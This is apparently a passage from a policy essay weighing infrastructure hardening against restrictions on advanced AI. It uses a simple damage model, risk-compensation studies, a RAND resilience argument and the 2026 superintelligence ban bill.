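A small model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Let $p$ be the chance of a first failure in each year that hasn't yet had one. A failure in the first year does 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The expected damage from the first failure is

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{N} p\,(1-p)^{t-1} g^{t-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of years the danger lasts. Suppose that $g$ is 1.2 and that protection lowers $p$ from 50% to 25%:

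| | No protection | Protection makes failures rarer | Protection also halves the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger never ends | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Danger ends after five years | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.51 |

If the danger never ends, halving the yearly chance of failure doubles the expected damage, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. If someone makes AI safe after five years, or stops it from getting more powerful, the same protection helps, because there is a fair chance that no failure happens before then. So the argument is most worrying when people do nothing with the extra time that protection gives them.

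The right-hand column is the one that matters for infrastructure. A town with a local power supply and a full water tank suffers less from any given attack, whereas chalk doesn't reduce the harm from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues also say that a climb with handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since handles make a fall less likely and help to slow it. They don't object to ordinary measures to limit damage unless those measures encourage faster development of more powerful AI, but they doubt that such measures can keep up with an AI powerful enough to destroy everything.

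A verified firewall makes no AI more powerful, and it works just as well if the operator uses no AI. A verified controller is more likely to encourage riskier uses of AI, because its purpose is to let companies give AI jobs that they would otherwise consider too dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI will attract more funding if it seems safe, and that more funding could bring the final disaster forward. A grid that ran safely on AI for two years would help make AI seem safe in this way.

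### Whether people relax once they feel protected

The more ordinary worry is that politicians will lose interest in restricting AI once they can point to a protected grid. There is no direct evidence on this, but researchers have looked for the same effect elsewhere.

Climate engineering is probably the closest parallel. Critics fear that if people hear about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, they will stop trying to cut emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this with more than 650 people, who could spend money on carbon offsets. Those who had learned about the spraying offset more than those who hadn't, apparently because they found the idea threatening.

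Research on whether safer cars lead to riskier driving is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers in safer cars took more risks, and that the extra pedestrian deaths cancelled out the lives saved inside the cars. But Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) found no significant sign that seat belts made people drive more dangerously.

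This result is mildly reassuring about individuals but not very informative about governments. The reaction that Merk and colleagues observed may not carry over, because a verified firewall isn't frightening. The people who bought carbon offsets also didn't have oil companies telling them that the spraying had solved the problem, whereas AI companies would have an obvious interest in presenting protected infrastructure as a reason not to restrict them.

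Protection could also weaken the will to act by preventing the small disasters that alert people to the danger. The attacks on waterworks in the summer of 2026 drew attention from Congress and the administration, and the Klobuchar–Schiff bill appeared in August. If every pump had been behind a good firewall, there would have been no floods and perhaps no bill. But the attacks prompted more protection and gave people little reason to restrict AI, since the public accounts don't attribute the attacks to it. Leaving towns exposed in the hope that an attack will persuade legislators to limit AI would be cruel and not clearly effective.

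### Resilience as a way to compete

Governments often resist limits on AI because they fear losing a race. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can help a country win. Jackson expects accidents with AI to become normal, as they are with other complicated technologies. In Jackson's view, developing advanced AI first only begins a long competition, and the outcome depends on how much of the benefit a country keeps after the damage from accidents is subtracted.

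Suppose AI is worth 100 units a year to each of two countries. The leader adopts it two years before the follower but loses 40 units a year to accidents and attacks, while the more resilient follower loses 10. Then $t$ years after the leader adopts AI, the leader has gained $60t$ and the follower $90(t-2)$. The follower catches up after six years and is ahead from then on.

The example works because the leader's early start is worth only two years of ordinary benefits. If being first let a country disable its rival, or build AI that improved itself faster than anyone could follow, there might be no marathon. Jackson's argument seems quite persuasive for the futures it addresses, which are those between abundance and catastrophe. For someone worried mainly about catastrophe, its value is political, because it gives a finance minister who doesn't care about rogue AI a reason to pay for backup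 power.

Jackson's argument doesn't settle whether resilience leads to more caution about AI or less. A government that accepts it may feel able to let other countries go first, or may equally conclude that a resilient country can adopt AI faster.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to deal with the technology. In November, Casar named as a priority for the next Congress a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports this in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

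These measures apply to developers, whereas the water bill applies to the places an attacker might hit. The two approaches are compatible. The ban wouldn't have prevented the password changes on those pump controllers in July, and $12,000 for each waterworks won't stop a company from training a superintelligence.

People who want to restrict AI disagree about how much hardening adds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail against a superintelligence, so they don't see it as a substitute for preventing one, and they consider it a dangerous distraction if politicians treat it as a substitute. Buterin wants both hardening and restrictions, with a temporary cut in computing power to give defenders time to finish. That fits the five-year row of the table above, where protection helps because the danger eventually ends.

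The two policies could still conflict over the AI that writes the proofs. A pause that left existing models in use would do little harm, since models available in 2026 have already verified a kernel and much of a messaging protocol. But if Reason is right that the bill would criminalise today's AI, the bill could take away the tools that made proofs much easier to produce. Legislators who want both verified infrastructure and a ban would need to exempt this work, or at least define the precursor traits narrowly enough that it doesn't need an exemption.
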